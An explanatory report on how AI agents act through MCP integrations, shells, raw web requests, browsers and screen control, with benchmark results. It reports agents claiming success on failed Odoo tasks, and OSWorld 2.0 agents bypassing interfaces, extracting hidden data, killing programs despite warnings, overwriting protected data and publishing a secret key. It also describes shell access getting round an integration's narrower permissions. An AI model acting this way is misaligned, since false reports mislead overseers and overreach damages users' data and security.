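# What AI agents can reach through terminals, code, browsers and screen control

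## What does it mean to say that an agent can reach a system?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs its next request. A language model on its own produces only text, so whether an agent can read a file, move a meeting or send a payment depends on which actions the software will carry out, on which machine, and under whose login. One way to estimate what agents can affect is to count the integrations that developers publish, which are connectors that each let agents use a particular service or program. But many agents also have a terminal or a web browser, which lets them operate systems that have no integration. If they do this often, the count is too low, perhaps by a lot.

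OpenAI publishes the code for its coding agent, Codex, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop step by step. The program builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the machine and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with given arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model calls the shell, the text interface through which users and agents run programs, with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

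Engineers call the software around the model the harness (some papers say "scaffolding"). It supplies the tools, runs the calls and enforces permissions. Bolin prints a sample of the tool list that Codex sends to the model, with four entries: a shell, a planning tool, a web search with outside web access switched off, and a weather forecast that the user has added through an integration. A count of integrations would include only the weather forecast and miss the shell, which can start any program on the machine that the harness permits. Codex puts the shell in a sandbox, which limits the folders it may write to and whether it may use the network. Tools from integrations run outside that sandbox and have to supply their own guardrails.

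The main open standard for integrations is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024 and gives applications a common way to connect to many systems. An application such as Claude or ChatGPT acts as the host and opens a separate connection to each MCP server. Under the MCP architecture, the host keeps the conversation and handles the user's decisions about authorization, while each server receives only the information it needs. The server usually provides access to another system, and Google's *MCP Reference* uses the word "proxy" for this role. Each server can offer many tools, so a count of servers can be very different from a count of tools. Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools for the Google Calendar server, including `list_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`.

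An agent's tools work on its environment, which is the machine, files, installed programs, network connections and logged-in sessions available to it. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key, an API token (a string that a program presents when it calls a service), or a browser session where someone has already signed in.

### Five routes to one calendar entry

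Suppose a user asks an agent to move a Thursday meeting from ten o'clock to three.

If the agent has the calendar integration, it calls `search_events` to find the meeting's identifier, then passes that identifier and the new start time to `update_event`. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the meeting keeps its length, and any fields the call omits stay unchanged. The request carries an access token, which the user obtained by signing in through OAuth, a common standard for granting a program limited access to an account. The token must include one of two named permissions, called scopes.

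An agent with a shell could use a command-line program instead. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) describes one, `gws`, whose developers meant it for both people and agents. It covers Calendar, Gmail, Drive and the rest of Google's office suite. It builds its commands at run time from Google's directory of its APIs, so new functions appear without a new release. It needs OAuth credentials too, and getting them may be harder than moving the meeting. InfoQ quotes a user who spent 45 minutes on the default setup and ran into scope limits and verification errors.

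The agent could also skip the program and send the web request from a line of code. Google's *Events* documentation describes a PATCH request that specifies the calendar and event and includes the new time in its body. This request accepts four scopes, including the two that work for the integration. The integration is stricter in one respect, because Google requires users to sign in to it through a client they have registered as serving an AI agent.

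With a browser, the agent opens the calendar's web page, finds the entry and edits it as the user would. The logged-in session serves as the credential, so nobody has to create a token. Screen control, which the industry calls computer use, reaches the service less directly. The harness takes a screenshot, the model responds with a click or keystrokes, and the harness performs them and takes another screenshot. Anthropic, whose Claude models can work this way, says the tool can interact with "any application or interface", which would include a desktop calendar with no web page.

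Some products try several of these in turn. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) describes Claude using connectors, Anthropic's word for integrations, to reach services such as Google Calendar. Without a connector, Claude can control the browser, mouse, keyboard and screen. Anthropic calls the connector the fastest and most reliable path, and ranks the browser second and the screen third. In such a product, a missing integration makes the job slower and more prone to error, but the agent still attempts it.

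Most of these routes depend on a credential as much as on a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, holds that tools define an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. In the study's example, ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, enables a browser tool and supplies the Google login, or enables a code tool and supplies API tokens. But without the login or tokens, ChatGPT could have the browser and code tools and still be unable to reach the Drive files through them.

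### Reading, changing, and doing it well

The scope on an agent's token determines whether it can only look up the meeting or also move it. Google describes one scope as "View events on all your calendars" and another as "View and edit events on all your calendars". The calendar server offers the same tools however the user signed in, but whether a call goes through depends on the token's scopes and on approval policies. So an agent with a view-only token can have `update_event` in its list of tools but be refused when it calls it.

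The editing scope also covers every event on all the user's calendars, although the user wanted only one meeting moved. By default, `update_event` emails guests about the change, so one call also affects people other than the user.

"Can" has two senses here. An agent's possible reach is the set of operations on systems that its environment and credentials permit, which a later section defines precisely. Its practical reach is the part of that set it can carry out reliably and at acceptable cost. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a trial in which the two differed. The agent had a shell, some brief examples and the database credentials for Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff records, but no tools made for Odoo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, it scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as entering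 a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor. Its performance broke down as the researchers added constraints. Under a rule to order only from American vendors, the agent picked firms whose names contained words like "American" or "Northern" and ignored the country field in the database.

The agent's possible reach was the same in the easy and hard scenarios, but its practical reach differed. The models in that trial date from 2025, so the difficulty at which agents fail has probably changed since. The agent also almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. An agent that fails at a task may still have written to the database, so practical reach describes what an agent can accomplish but is a poor guide to what it can damage.

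### Kinds of tools

Researchers sort tools by generality and by whether they serve perception, reasoning or action. A narrow-purpose tool works with one service or one kind of operation, while a general-purpose tool can operate many systems that its maker never named. Perception tools read, reasoning tools analyse, and action tools change something outside the model. The US standards agency NIST published this threefold division in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, and NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* classes calendar tools as action tools. Stein combines the two classifications and gives an example for each pairing.

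| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

A shell is hard to place in this grid because it can print a file with one command and delete it with the next. You therefore can't tell from the label "action tool" what an agent did with the shell in a given session. NIST's second scheme partly solves this by classifying whole set-ups by their permissions (read-only, constrained writing or writing) and by whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material. A coding agent in a trusted repository may write freely among trusted files. Computer use also has full write permission, but the agent works with whatever is on the screen,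 which may be untrusted.

### Why anyone counts integrations

Developers publish integrations on open platforms such as GitHub, with a date and a description, and anyone can collect them without asking a company for its usage logs. Integrations also tend to appear there before AI companies add them to their own products. Stein, who analysed some 177,000 MCP tools, cites an unofficial Google Calendar server that was published on GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Early notice might matter more for tools that move money, because a financial regulator would want to know that agents can access payment systems before large numbers of people use agents that way. Stein treats the resulting figures as a lower bound on what agents can do, since developers also build private tools.

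### The argument against the count

The objection to the count goes further than private tools. It runs as follows:

1. General-purpose tools can operate the interfaces that people use.
2. Agents in actual use have such tools.
3. Agents use them well enough to get things done.
4. Access to a system, in the form of environments and credentials, therefore limits what agents affect more than the existence of an integration does.

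If agents have tools that can operate interfaces made for people, a count of integrations understates what they could possibly reach. Showing that it also understates what they can reach in practice requires the claim about skill. The claim about access is the most ambitious, because accepting it means measuring something other than integrations. Under that claim, the count can also overstate reach, since a published calendar server doesn't give agents access to anyone's calendar until someone installs it and signs in.

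The claim that general tools can operate human interfaces can be tested by trying them on software that has no integration, including old desktop programs and badly built websites. Success across many kinds of software would support the claim. Failures count against it if they come from the interface itself, such as a check that a person is present, and persist across generations of models. A failure that disappears with the next model shows only that the earlier model lacked skill.

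The best evidence of whether deployed agents have these tools is what products ship with, what administrators leave switched on, and which tools appear in records of real sessions. A product's feature list is weak evidence, since the web search in Bolin's sample was listed even though its outside access was disabled. If most organisations remove the shell and the browser and leave agents with a few approved integrations, the count is a better guide than its critics think.

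Measuring skill requires comparing how the same model does the same task through a general tool and through a dedicated one, and recording success, cost and side effects for both. What counts as "well enough" depends on the purpose. A business would not accept an agent that misfiles one invoice in ten, but someone worried about misuse may care about a tool that works one time in ten if the agent can try again.

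The claim about access is harder to test because it requires changing either the integration or the credential while keeping the other fixed. The claim gains support if agents keep working after somebody removes the integration but stop when somebody withdraws the credential, and loses support if agents with every necessary credential can't do the task until they get a dedicated tool. In practice, integrations and credentials often change together. For example, Google's quick setup for personal use of its calendar server switches on the services and creates the sign-in client on a single page, so the integration came with an easier way to get the credential. If agents began editing many more calendars after such a release, either the integration or the easier access could explain it, unless someone had recorded which agents already had access.

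## How does an agent use a service through a terminal, code or raw HTTP?

GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, documents three text-based ways to open a pull request, so the routes are easy to compare. A pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch of a project (a separate line of edits) into another branch. Suppose an agent has fixed how a library catalogue sorts dates. It has pushed the fix to a branch called `fix-dates` in the GitHub project `catalogue`, which the account `riverside` owns. It now has to open a pull request to merge `fix-dates` into `main`.

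### One pull request, three routes

If the user has connected GitHub's MCP server, the model writes a call to one of the server's tools:

```
create_pull_request
{"owner": "riverside", "repo": "catalogue",
 "title": "Fix date sorting", "head": "fix-dates", "base": "main"}
```

GitHub (2026) marks these five arguments as required in its server documentation. The harness puts the tool's name and arguments in a message and sends it to the server. Veryfront's *GitHub create pr*, which documents another company's GitHub tool, shows that such a message uses a method called `tools/call`, with the name and arguments as its parameters. The server then makes its own request to GitHub's API.

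The credential is added at the server or on the way to it, so the model writes nothing about it. Someone who runs the server on their own machine puts a personal access token in a setting that the server reads when it starts. With the version GitHub hosts, the user signs in through OAuth or has the harness attach the token to its messages.

An agent with a shell can write a command instead:

```
gh pr create --repo riverside/catalogue --base main --head fix-dates \
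  --title "Fix date sorting" --body "Sorts by year, then by month."
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line program. The harness needs no code specific to pull requests. It passes the command to the shell, the shell starts `gh`, and `gh` contacts GitHub using the login the user set up earlier. If the request succeeds, `gh` prints the address of the new pull request, and the harness returns that text to the model.

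GitHub's manual page *gh pr create* describes behavior that can cause problems for an agent. If the command lacks a title or body, `gh` stops and prompts for them, and an agent that can't answer may get stuck. Unless the command names the branch with `--head`, `gh` also prompts for where to push a branch that isn't fully on GitHub and offers to create a fork, a separate copy of the project that holds only its default branch. The `--dry-run` option prints the details instead of creating the pull request, but it may still push changes, so an agent could alter something on GitHub while checking what a command would do.

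The third route uses `curl`, a common program for sending web requests:

```
curl -X POST "$GITHUB_API/repos/riverside/catalogue/pulls" \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN" \
  -d '{"title": "Fix date sorting", "head": "fix-dates", "base": "main"}'
```

`$GITHUB_API` stands for the address of GitHub's API server and `$GITHUB_TOKEN` for the token. The shell replaces both with their stored values just before it runs `curl`. The token is sent in a header, a labelled line that precedes the request's content. The model can write this command without being given the token, although the same shell could also print it. An agent with a code interpreter could send an identical request with a few lines of Python.

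According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, a fine-grained token must include write permission for pull requests to create one. In a public project, the account also needs write access to the branch with the changes. GitHub returns status 201 and a description of the new pull request if the request succeeds, 403 if GitHub refuses it, or 422 if something in it is invalid.

Each route creates the same pull request, with the same title and branches, under the account the credential belongs to. A count of integrations includes only the first route. It would include GitHub, which has an MCP server, but it would miss a service that has a public API and no MCP server, even though an agent can still send that service web requests.

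The routes also differ in how narrowly a user can limit them. GitHub's server has a read-only mode and can offer a single tool, so a user could let an agent open pull requests and do nothing else through the server. But GitHub lists the same token scope, `repo`, for both `create_pull_request` and `delete_file`. If the agent also has a shell and can access the token, it could still delete files with `curl` despite the server's limits.

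### Programs and services the model has not met

A model can often write a correct command for `git`, `curl` or another common program with no description in its prompt, because it was trained on many manuals, scripts and forum answers that contain such commands. For an MCP tool, the harness has to supply a schema that gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments, because the model can request only the tools it is offered, and the tool may be too new to appear in its training data. The shell needs a schema too, but a short one, since it is a single tool that takes a command.

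When a model doesn't know a program, the agent can look up how to use it. For example, running `gh pr create --help` prints the available options. If the program isn't on the machine, the agent can try to install it. If no program exists for the service, the agent can read the API documentation and write a small client, a script that sends requests to the service and interprets the replies. It then runs the script, reads any error and tries again.

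Some errors are much easier to fix than others. A 422 error from GitHub may mean that the agent misspelled a branch name, in which case it can list the branches and correct the request. Arch Linux's copy of the *gh pr create* manual lists exit code 4 as "Authentication required". Rewriting the command won't fix that error, because somebody has to log in or the agent has to find a credential.

Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, describes an agent writing a tool it lacked. Zechner was building a program to collect data from a website and wanted it to use an existing login. The program needed cookies, the small pieces of data a browser sends to show that it is signed in, but these were a kind that browsers hide from scripts running inside a web page. The agent's existing tool ran inside the page, so it couldn't read them. Zechner asked Claude to write a tool that could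 and add it to the agent's instructions, and says this took less than a minute. A count of published integrations at the time would have missed this tool. The tool also gave a program access to a logged-in session, so an agent that writes its own clients may be able to extend where its credentials work.

### From CodeAct to the argument over MCP

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced CodeAct, an agent that acted by writing Python, which the harness ran, instead of making structured calls to one tool at a time. To find the cheapest of fifty suppliers, an agent that calls one tool at a time might request fifty prices and read fifty replies. With Python, it can write a loop that checks every price and prints one line. Ivanov and colleagues cite a success rate 20% higher for CodeAct than for structured or plain-text tool calls on tasks unrelated to coding. Models have changed so much since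 then that the figure is mainly of historical interest, but a loop still lets any model read one line instead of fifty replies.

Coding agents made this approach common in 2025. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each give a model a shell and a way to edit files. Ivanov and colleagues report more than 4.4 million weekly downloads of Claude Code, though automated installations can inflate download counts. They also found people using coding agents to prepare taxes and organise their notes. Anthropic renamed its developer kit from the Claude Code SDK to the Agent SDK.

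In November 2025, developers were arguing on social media about whether an agent that can already run programs and write code needs MCP servers. In an essay that month, Zechner argues that in many situations a developer doesn't need or want one, but says that an earlier, very light benchmark found agents could work efficiently with or without MCP servers when set up with care.

Zechner's first complaint is that popular MCP servers take up a lot of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. These servers have to meet many users' needs, so they include many tools with long descriptions. Playwright MCP, a server for controlling a browser, has 21 tools whose descriptions use 13,700 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or 6.8% of Claude's context. Chrome DevTools MCP has 26 tools and uses 18,000 tokens, or 9%. Zechner also finds MCP servers hard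 to extend and combine. To extend one, the developer and the agent first have to understand someone else's code. A result from a server has to pass through the model's context before the agent can save it or pass it to another tool, while a shell command can send its output directly to a file or another command.

Zechner's replacement was four short scripts that start Chrome, open a page, run JavaScript in the page and take a screenshot. The instructions for all four take 225 tokens, about a sixtieth of what Playwright MCP uses. The instructions can be this short because the model can already write JavaScript and interpret the structure of web pages. The agent reads them only in sessions that need a browser.

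Part of that saving comes from the four scripts doing less than the 21 tools they replace. Users can also reduce the number of tools a server offers, and GitHub advises enabling only the groups an agent needs, to save context and help the model choose between tools. Zechner reports token counts and personal experience but no success rates; a later section covers the controlled comparisons. Zechner acknowledges that the approach needs somewhere to run code and that developers must organise and maintain their own scripts.

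The script that starts Chrome can copy the user's browser profile, including its logins, and Zechner's shortcut for launching Claude Code turns off the permission prompts. An agent set up this way can act on any site where Zechner is logged in, without asking first.

### One program for an office suite

The command-line approach has since spread to ordinary office services. The program `gws`, from the calendar example, came out in early March 2026, according to heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal*, which treats it as a Google release. Huxiu's Chinese article *谷歌员工开发AI Agent工具后遭解雇，GitHub星标28000仍未幸免* (2026) attributes it to one Google employee, Justin Poehnelt, and says Google later announced a similar official program.

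That official program, the Workspace CLI, became generally available on November 24, 2026, together with Google's MCP servers for Workspace. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) recommends the servers for agents that run in the cloud or on the web, and the command-line program for agents with a terminal, whether on a developer's machine or in a sandbox. The program finds its available commands at run time and comes with "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. Models trained before its release can't have learned its commands, so the agent has to read something first, as it does with MCP, and the shell loses some of its advantage.

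Like Zechner, Google says in favour of the command-line program that agents can chain several tools in a terminal and so use fewer tokens. But it also calls the MCP servers efficient, because they return summaries where the older API returns raw data. So Google sees the two as suited to different kinds of agent. A count of MCP servers would include the eight Workspace servers but not the command-line program.

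Google's servers also do less than the API underneath them. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, compared the two service by service and found that the Docs, Slides and Tasks servers nearly match the API. The Gmail server can search mail, read it and create drafts, but Google reserves the tools for sending, replying and forwarding for approved partners. The Drive server can create a report but can't move it to another folder or share it. An agent that sends its own web requests can do all of these things if its token has the right scopes. Counting the tools on Google's servers would therefore understate what such an agent can do, even for services with an official integration.

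Smith quotes Google's terms as requiring any tool that an AI agent drives to use "a Google MCP" from February 1, 2027, instead of sending requests directly. KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command-line program will also satisfy the rule, which Smith doesn't mention. The rule won't affect scripts that don't use AI. Smith says that direct requests from agents will still work, at the standard usage limits, but that Google may cut off the tool or suspend the account.

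### Business tasks with only a shell

GitHub is a favourable example for the shell because companies train coding agents for this kind of work. Ivanov and colleagues ran a trial with Odoo at Agentic Labs that better tests whether the method also works for other jobs. They filled a copy of Odoo with a fictional company's products, vendors, price lists and delivery times. The agent had only a shell, a database login and basic examples of five of Odoo's data models, so it had to work out the rest by running scripts and reading the output.

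Each task came with business rules. In one task, one customer needed 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another needed 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise procurement costs and not raise the list price. It had to decide how to divide the existing stock and what to manufacture, then enter the sales, manufacturing and purchase orders. A separate program then compared the database with a correct end state and checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records properly and followed the rules.

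The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The easy ones gave the agent so little trouble that challenging it took at least five decisions and five constraints. At medium difficulty, it tended to find plans that worked but cost more than necessary. In the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints. GPT-5 planned as well as Claude or better, but scored lower because it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo. Those are the mistakes a dedicated tool seems most likely to prevent.

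Most of the other reported failures came from the agent's reasoning about the business. When asked to write off circuit boards with water damage, the agent assumed the company kept them in a fridge. It searched for a storage location called "Fridge", found nothing, and concluded someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. In another task, it split up an employee's holiday despite a rule that days off had to be consecutive. Sometimes it looked up margins and delivery times correctly but left them out of its plan.

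The agent almost always reported success anyway, and Ivanov and colleagues suggest that uneven feedback from Odoo explains this overconfidence. A script with a wrong field name fails with an error message, which the agent can use to fix it. But Odoo accepts an order that breaks company policy without an error, so a script that ran cleanly looked like a finished job. Trying a command, reading the error and trying again makes a shell very useful with unfamiliar software, but it only helps with mistakes that the software detects.

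A dedicated tool could add some of the missing checks. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a banking agent whose `transfer_funds` tool blocks prohibited transfers. They expect such tools to stay important in the near term, but note that each one handles only one kind of failure. They think general methods will eventually work better. Their trial can't show which approach is better, because they didn't run the same scenarios with tools made for Odoo.

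## How does an agent use software that offers only a screen?

Much software doesn't accept instructions from other programs, so an agent can't control it with commands or web requests. A warehouse may still run an inventory program from the 1990s with no API or commands, and a company's expenses form may exist only as a page on its internal network. To use either one, an agent has to work roughly as an employee does, by looking at the screen, clicking or typing, and looking again.

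### The loop

Suppose the agent has to record a delivery of 40 boxes in that stock program. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model finds the "Quantity" box in the picture and returns an action such as `click(640, 312)`, which gives a position in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen. The harness passes the click to the operating system, and the program receives it as though it came from a mouse. The harness then waits a moment and takes another screenshot. If the cursor is now in the box, the model returns an action that types `40`. If a warning about disk space has covered the box, the model has to deal with that first. The loop runs until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches its step limit.

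A coding agent works in the same kind of loop, but its shell returns text, and a failed command usually produces an error message. A click that misses by ten pixels may change nothing on the screen, so the model has to notice that the click failed.

Checking the screen after each action takes time. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, adds a three-second pause after each action. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task, so the pauses alone came to about 16 minutes. Some harnesses let the model send several actions at once, such as clicking a box, typing a number and pressing Tab. With that option, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 turns per task instead of 191 and finished slightly more tasks. But the model has to choose the later actions before it sees what the first one did.

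### Page code, accessibility trees and pixels

In a browser, the agent can often work without screenshots. A web page is a tree of elements, each with a type and often a name, and an automation program can use the tree to find the "Submit" button and click it wherever it is on the page. Zechner's script for running JavaScript in a page works on this tree. The method needs a browser that accepts commands from another program. It gives the model exact text, including text further down the page that a screenshot would cut off. It fails on pages that draw their contents as a single image, as some maps and design programs do, and a saved script can stop working after a redesign renames the elements it looks for. It also works only in the browser, so the agent can't use it to operate the stock program.

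Desktop programs may offer something similar in the accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on the screen. It exists for screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind people. For the stock program, the tree might list a text box named "Quantity", its current value and its position. An agent can use the tree only if the program's developers labelled the controls. An old program may list a dozen buttons with no names. A window onto a remote computer may list nothing useful, because it receives only a picture of the other machine's screen.

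Pixel-based control needs only a screenshot and a way to send mouse and keyboard events, so it works with the widest range of software. However, the model has to find everything from the image alone. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can point to the right control in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

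Even an agent that reads the screen correctly can misclick if the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to book a hotel on a site where an advertisement drifts across the page. The model correctly locates the advertisement's close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A person would follow the button with the mouse, and an agent working from the page's code could probably have found it in its new place.

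Most leading agents now rely on pixels. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a benchmark of shorter tasks, shows that none of the top entries used the accessibility tree. AutoGLM-OS, a small model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, scored 47.3% with the tree in August 2025, and a version from the following month scored 48.0% without it. The model had also changed, so this is weak evidence about the tree's effect, but the agent evidently didn't depend on it.

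### What becomes reachable

Screen control extends an agent's reach because nobody has to build a connector. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes GPT-6 Astra as designed to navigate software much as a person does, where developers would otherwise build an integration for every application. OSWorld 2.0 illustrates the range of uses with tasks involving an old reimbursement portal, a visa application, an insurance claim, a music notation editor, an audio workstation and FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts.

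Once someone has signed in to a website, the site treats whoever controls that browser as the user. An agent working in the user's own browser profile can therefore read the user's mail, approve invoices that the user may approve, and buy things with a stored card. Its access is as wide as the user's unless the harness restricts it, because it isn't limited by a token with a stated scope, as it would be with Google's calendar server. The agent can also act as the user in a desktop program left open and logged in. In a fresh browser, it has none of the user's access until someone signs in. Some sites check for bots or ask for the password again, which a later section covers.

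### Short tasks

OSWorld-Verified is a 2025 revision of OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in 2024. The original has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and a program checks the resulting files and settings. Xie and colleagues found that people completed about 72% of the tasks.

Yutori lists results for single models that worked from the screen alone, with up to 100 steps and no separate way to run code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August. The first of these results clearly above the human figure date from April 2026. A system from the company Simular reached 72.6% in December 2025, but it also ran code and chose among ten attempts.

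The human score comes from the older version of the tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that finishes 86% of short jobs on ordinary desktop software can clearly operate that software. It also fails about one job in seven, which is a lot for work a company does thousands of times a month.

### Long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's reimbursement guide, collect receipts from an email account, match them to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report and enter the claim in the old portal. An email that changes the claim may arrive partway through, and the agent should ask the user if the evidence conflicts.

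Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires all of them. An agent that fills in the whole claim but enters one wrong account code would get most of the partial credit and no credit for completion. The two measures can rank models differently. In the benchmark makers' runs, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

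Scores have risen quickly since those runs in June 2026. Many of the newer figures come from the companies that sell the models, and each company uses its own test settings. The table takes its figures from OpenAI and from Steel, a leaderboard that records those settings. Only rows with the same tester and the same tasks are comparable.

| Model or agent | Partial score | Full completion | Tester and settings |
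|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Benchmark's makers, June tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Benchmark's makers, June tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, August tasks, Meta's own harness |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, also a partner, on its own agent |
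| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, August tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, August tasks, with changes to tasks and grading |

Some models have several scores, which show roughly how much the settings matter. Claude Opus 5 has partial scores of 68.3%, 70.2% and 70.6% from three set-ups, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 62.6% to 65.7%. Gaps of two or three points between testers therefore mean little. Neither source includes a run of Fable 5.1 under the official settings, so it's hard to say how much of its lead comes from the changes Anthropic made.

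The number of steps allowed can matter far more. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% with 150 steps to 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. Over the same range, GPT-5.5, which sends several actions per step, rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. GPT-5.5 therefore scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.7 with 150 steps, but about the same with 500.

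In late November 2026, Steel listed no OSWorld 2.0 score for that month's new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did report results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which cost more than three times as much to run. But agents taking that exam can also use a shell, code and APIs, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models control a screen.

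### Time and money

In the makers' runs, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Most attempts failed, so the cost per finished task was about $350 for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5. Simular reports that Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per finished task.

OpenAI estimates from a simulation that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, against 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying the model can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Forty minutes is well under the 1.6 hours a person typically needs, although OpenAI left out the tasks that require internet access. But the person finishes the task in that time, while the agent's partial score is 72.6%, so somebody may still have to find and fix what it missed. For an expense claim, that could take much of the time saved.

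### How much of the score comes from the screen

Agents working on a desktop also use its terminal. *OSWorld 2.0* classified what four models did during their tasks. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between those and the visible interface. Other developers give the agent a separate shell. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that used both screen control and a command line on the same benchmark.

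This makes the scores a less direct measure of screen control than they seem. An agent can edit a spreadsheet by changing its file, but it can't do that with a stock program that keeps its data on a locked server. The shortcuts can also cause errors. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7, which stayed closer to the visible program, kept the workbook intact but missed one approval.

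Agents can use shortcuts to get around an interface's limits. In 216 attempts, agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. One agent kept killing LibreOffice and ignoring its warnings about document recovery. Another published a project to GitLab with a secret API key still in one of its files. Newer models seem to behave better. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

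### Many steps, many chances to fail

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks and tested four models once on each chain. GPT-5.5 did best when it received the tasks one at a time, passing 63% of the individual tasks but only 31% of the chains. Most of that gap arises because completing a chain requires passing every task in it. An agent with an independent 63% chance on each task would complete 40% of two-task chains, 25% of three-task chains and 16% of four-task chains. With similar numbers of each length, that averages about 27%, slightly below GPT-5.5's 31%.

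The same arithmetic is harsher for single steps. An agent that got each step right 99.4% of the time, and could never repair a mistake, would finish about 15% of 318-step jobs. Opus 4.7, which averaged that many steps when it acted once per screenshot, finished 13.9%. Real agents can repair mistakes, so their steps are probably less reliable than 99.4%, but recovery and repair took up less than 7% of their effort in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20–24% of their attempts at tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison finished any task that takes a person over 163 minutes.

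Missed clicks cause few of these failures. Agents overlook a message that changes the budget, forget a figure they read 200 steps earlier, or submit a visa form without the financial evidence they should have asked the user for. Siu and colleagues classified 320 failures. In 60% of them, the agent had produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format, while only 3% came from technical faults such as a file that wouldn't open.

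A task that is easy for a person isn't always easy for an agent. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the models tested, and 44% were hard. Reasons include moving pop-ups and having to check an edited video from a few still frames. Live sites may well be harder, because the benchmark uses its own copies of websites, which don't block bots or change their layout.

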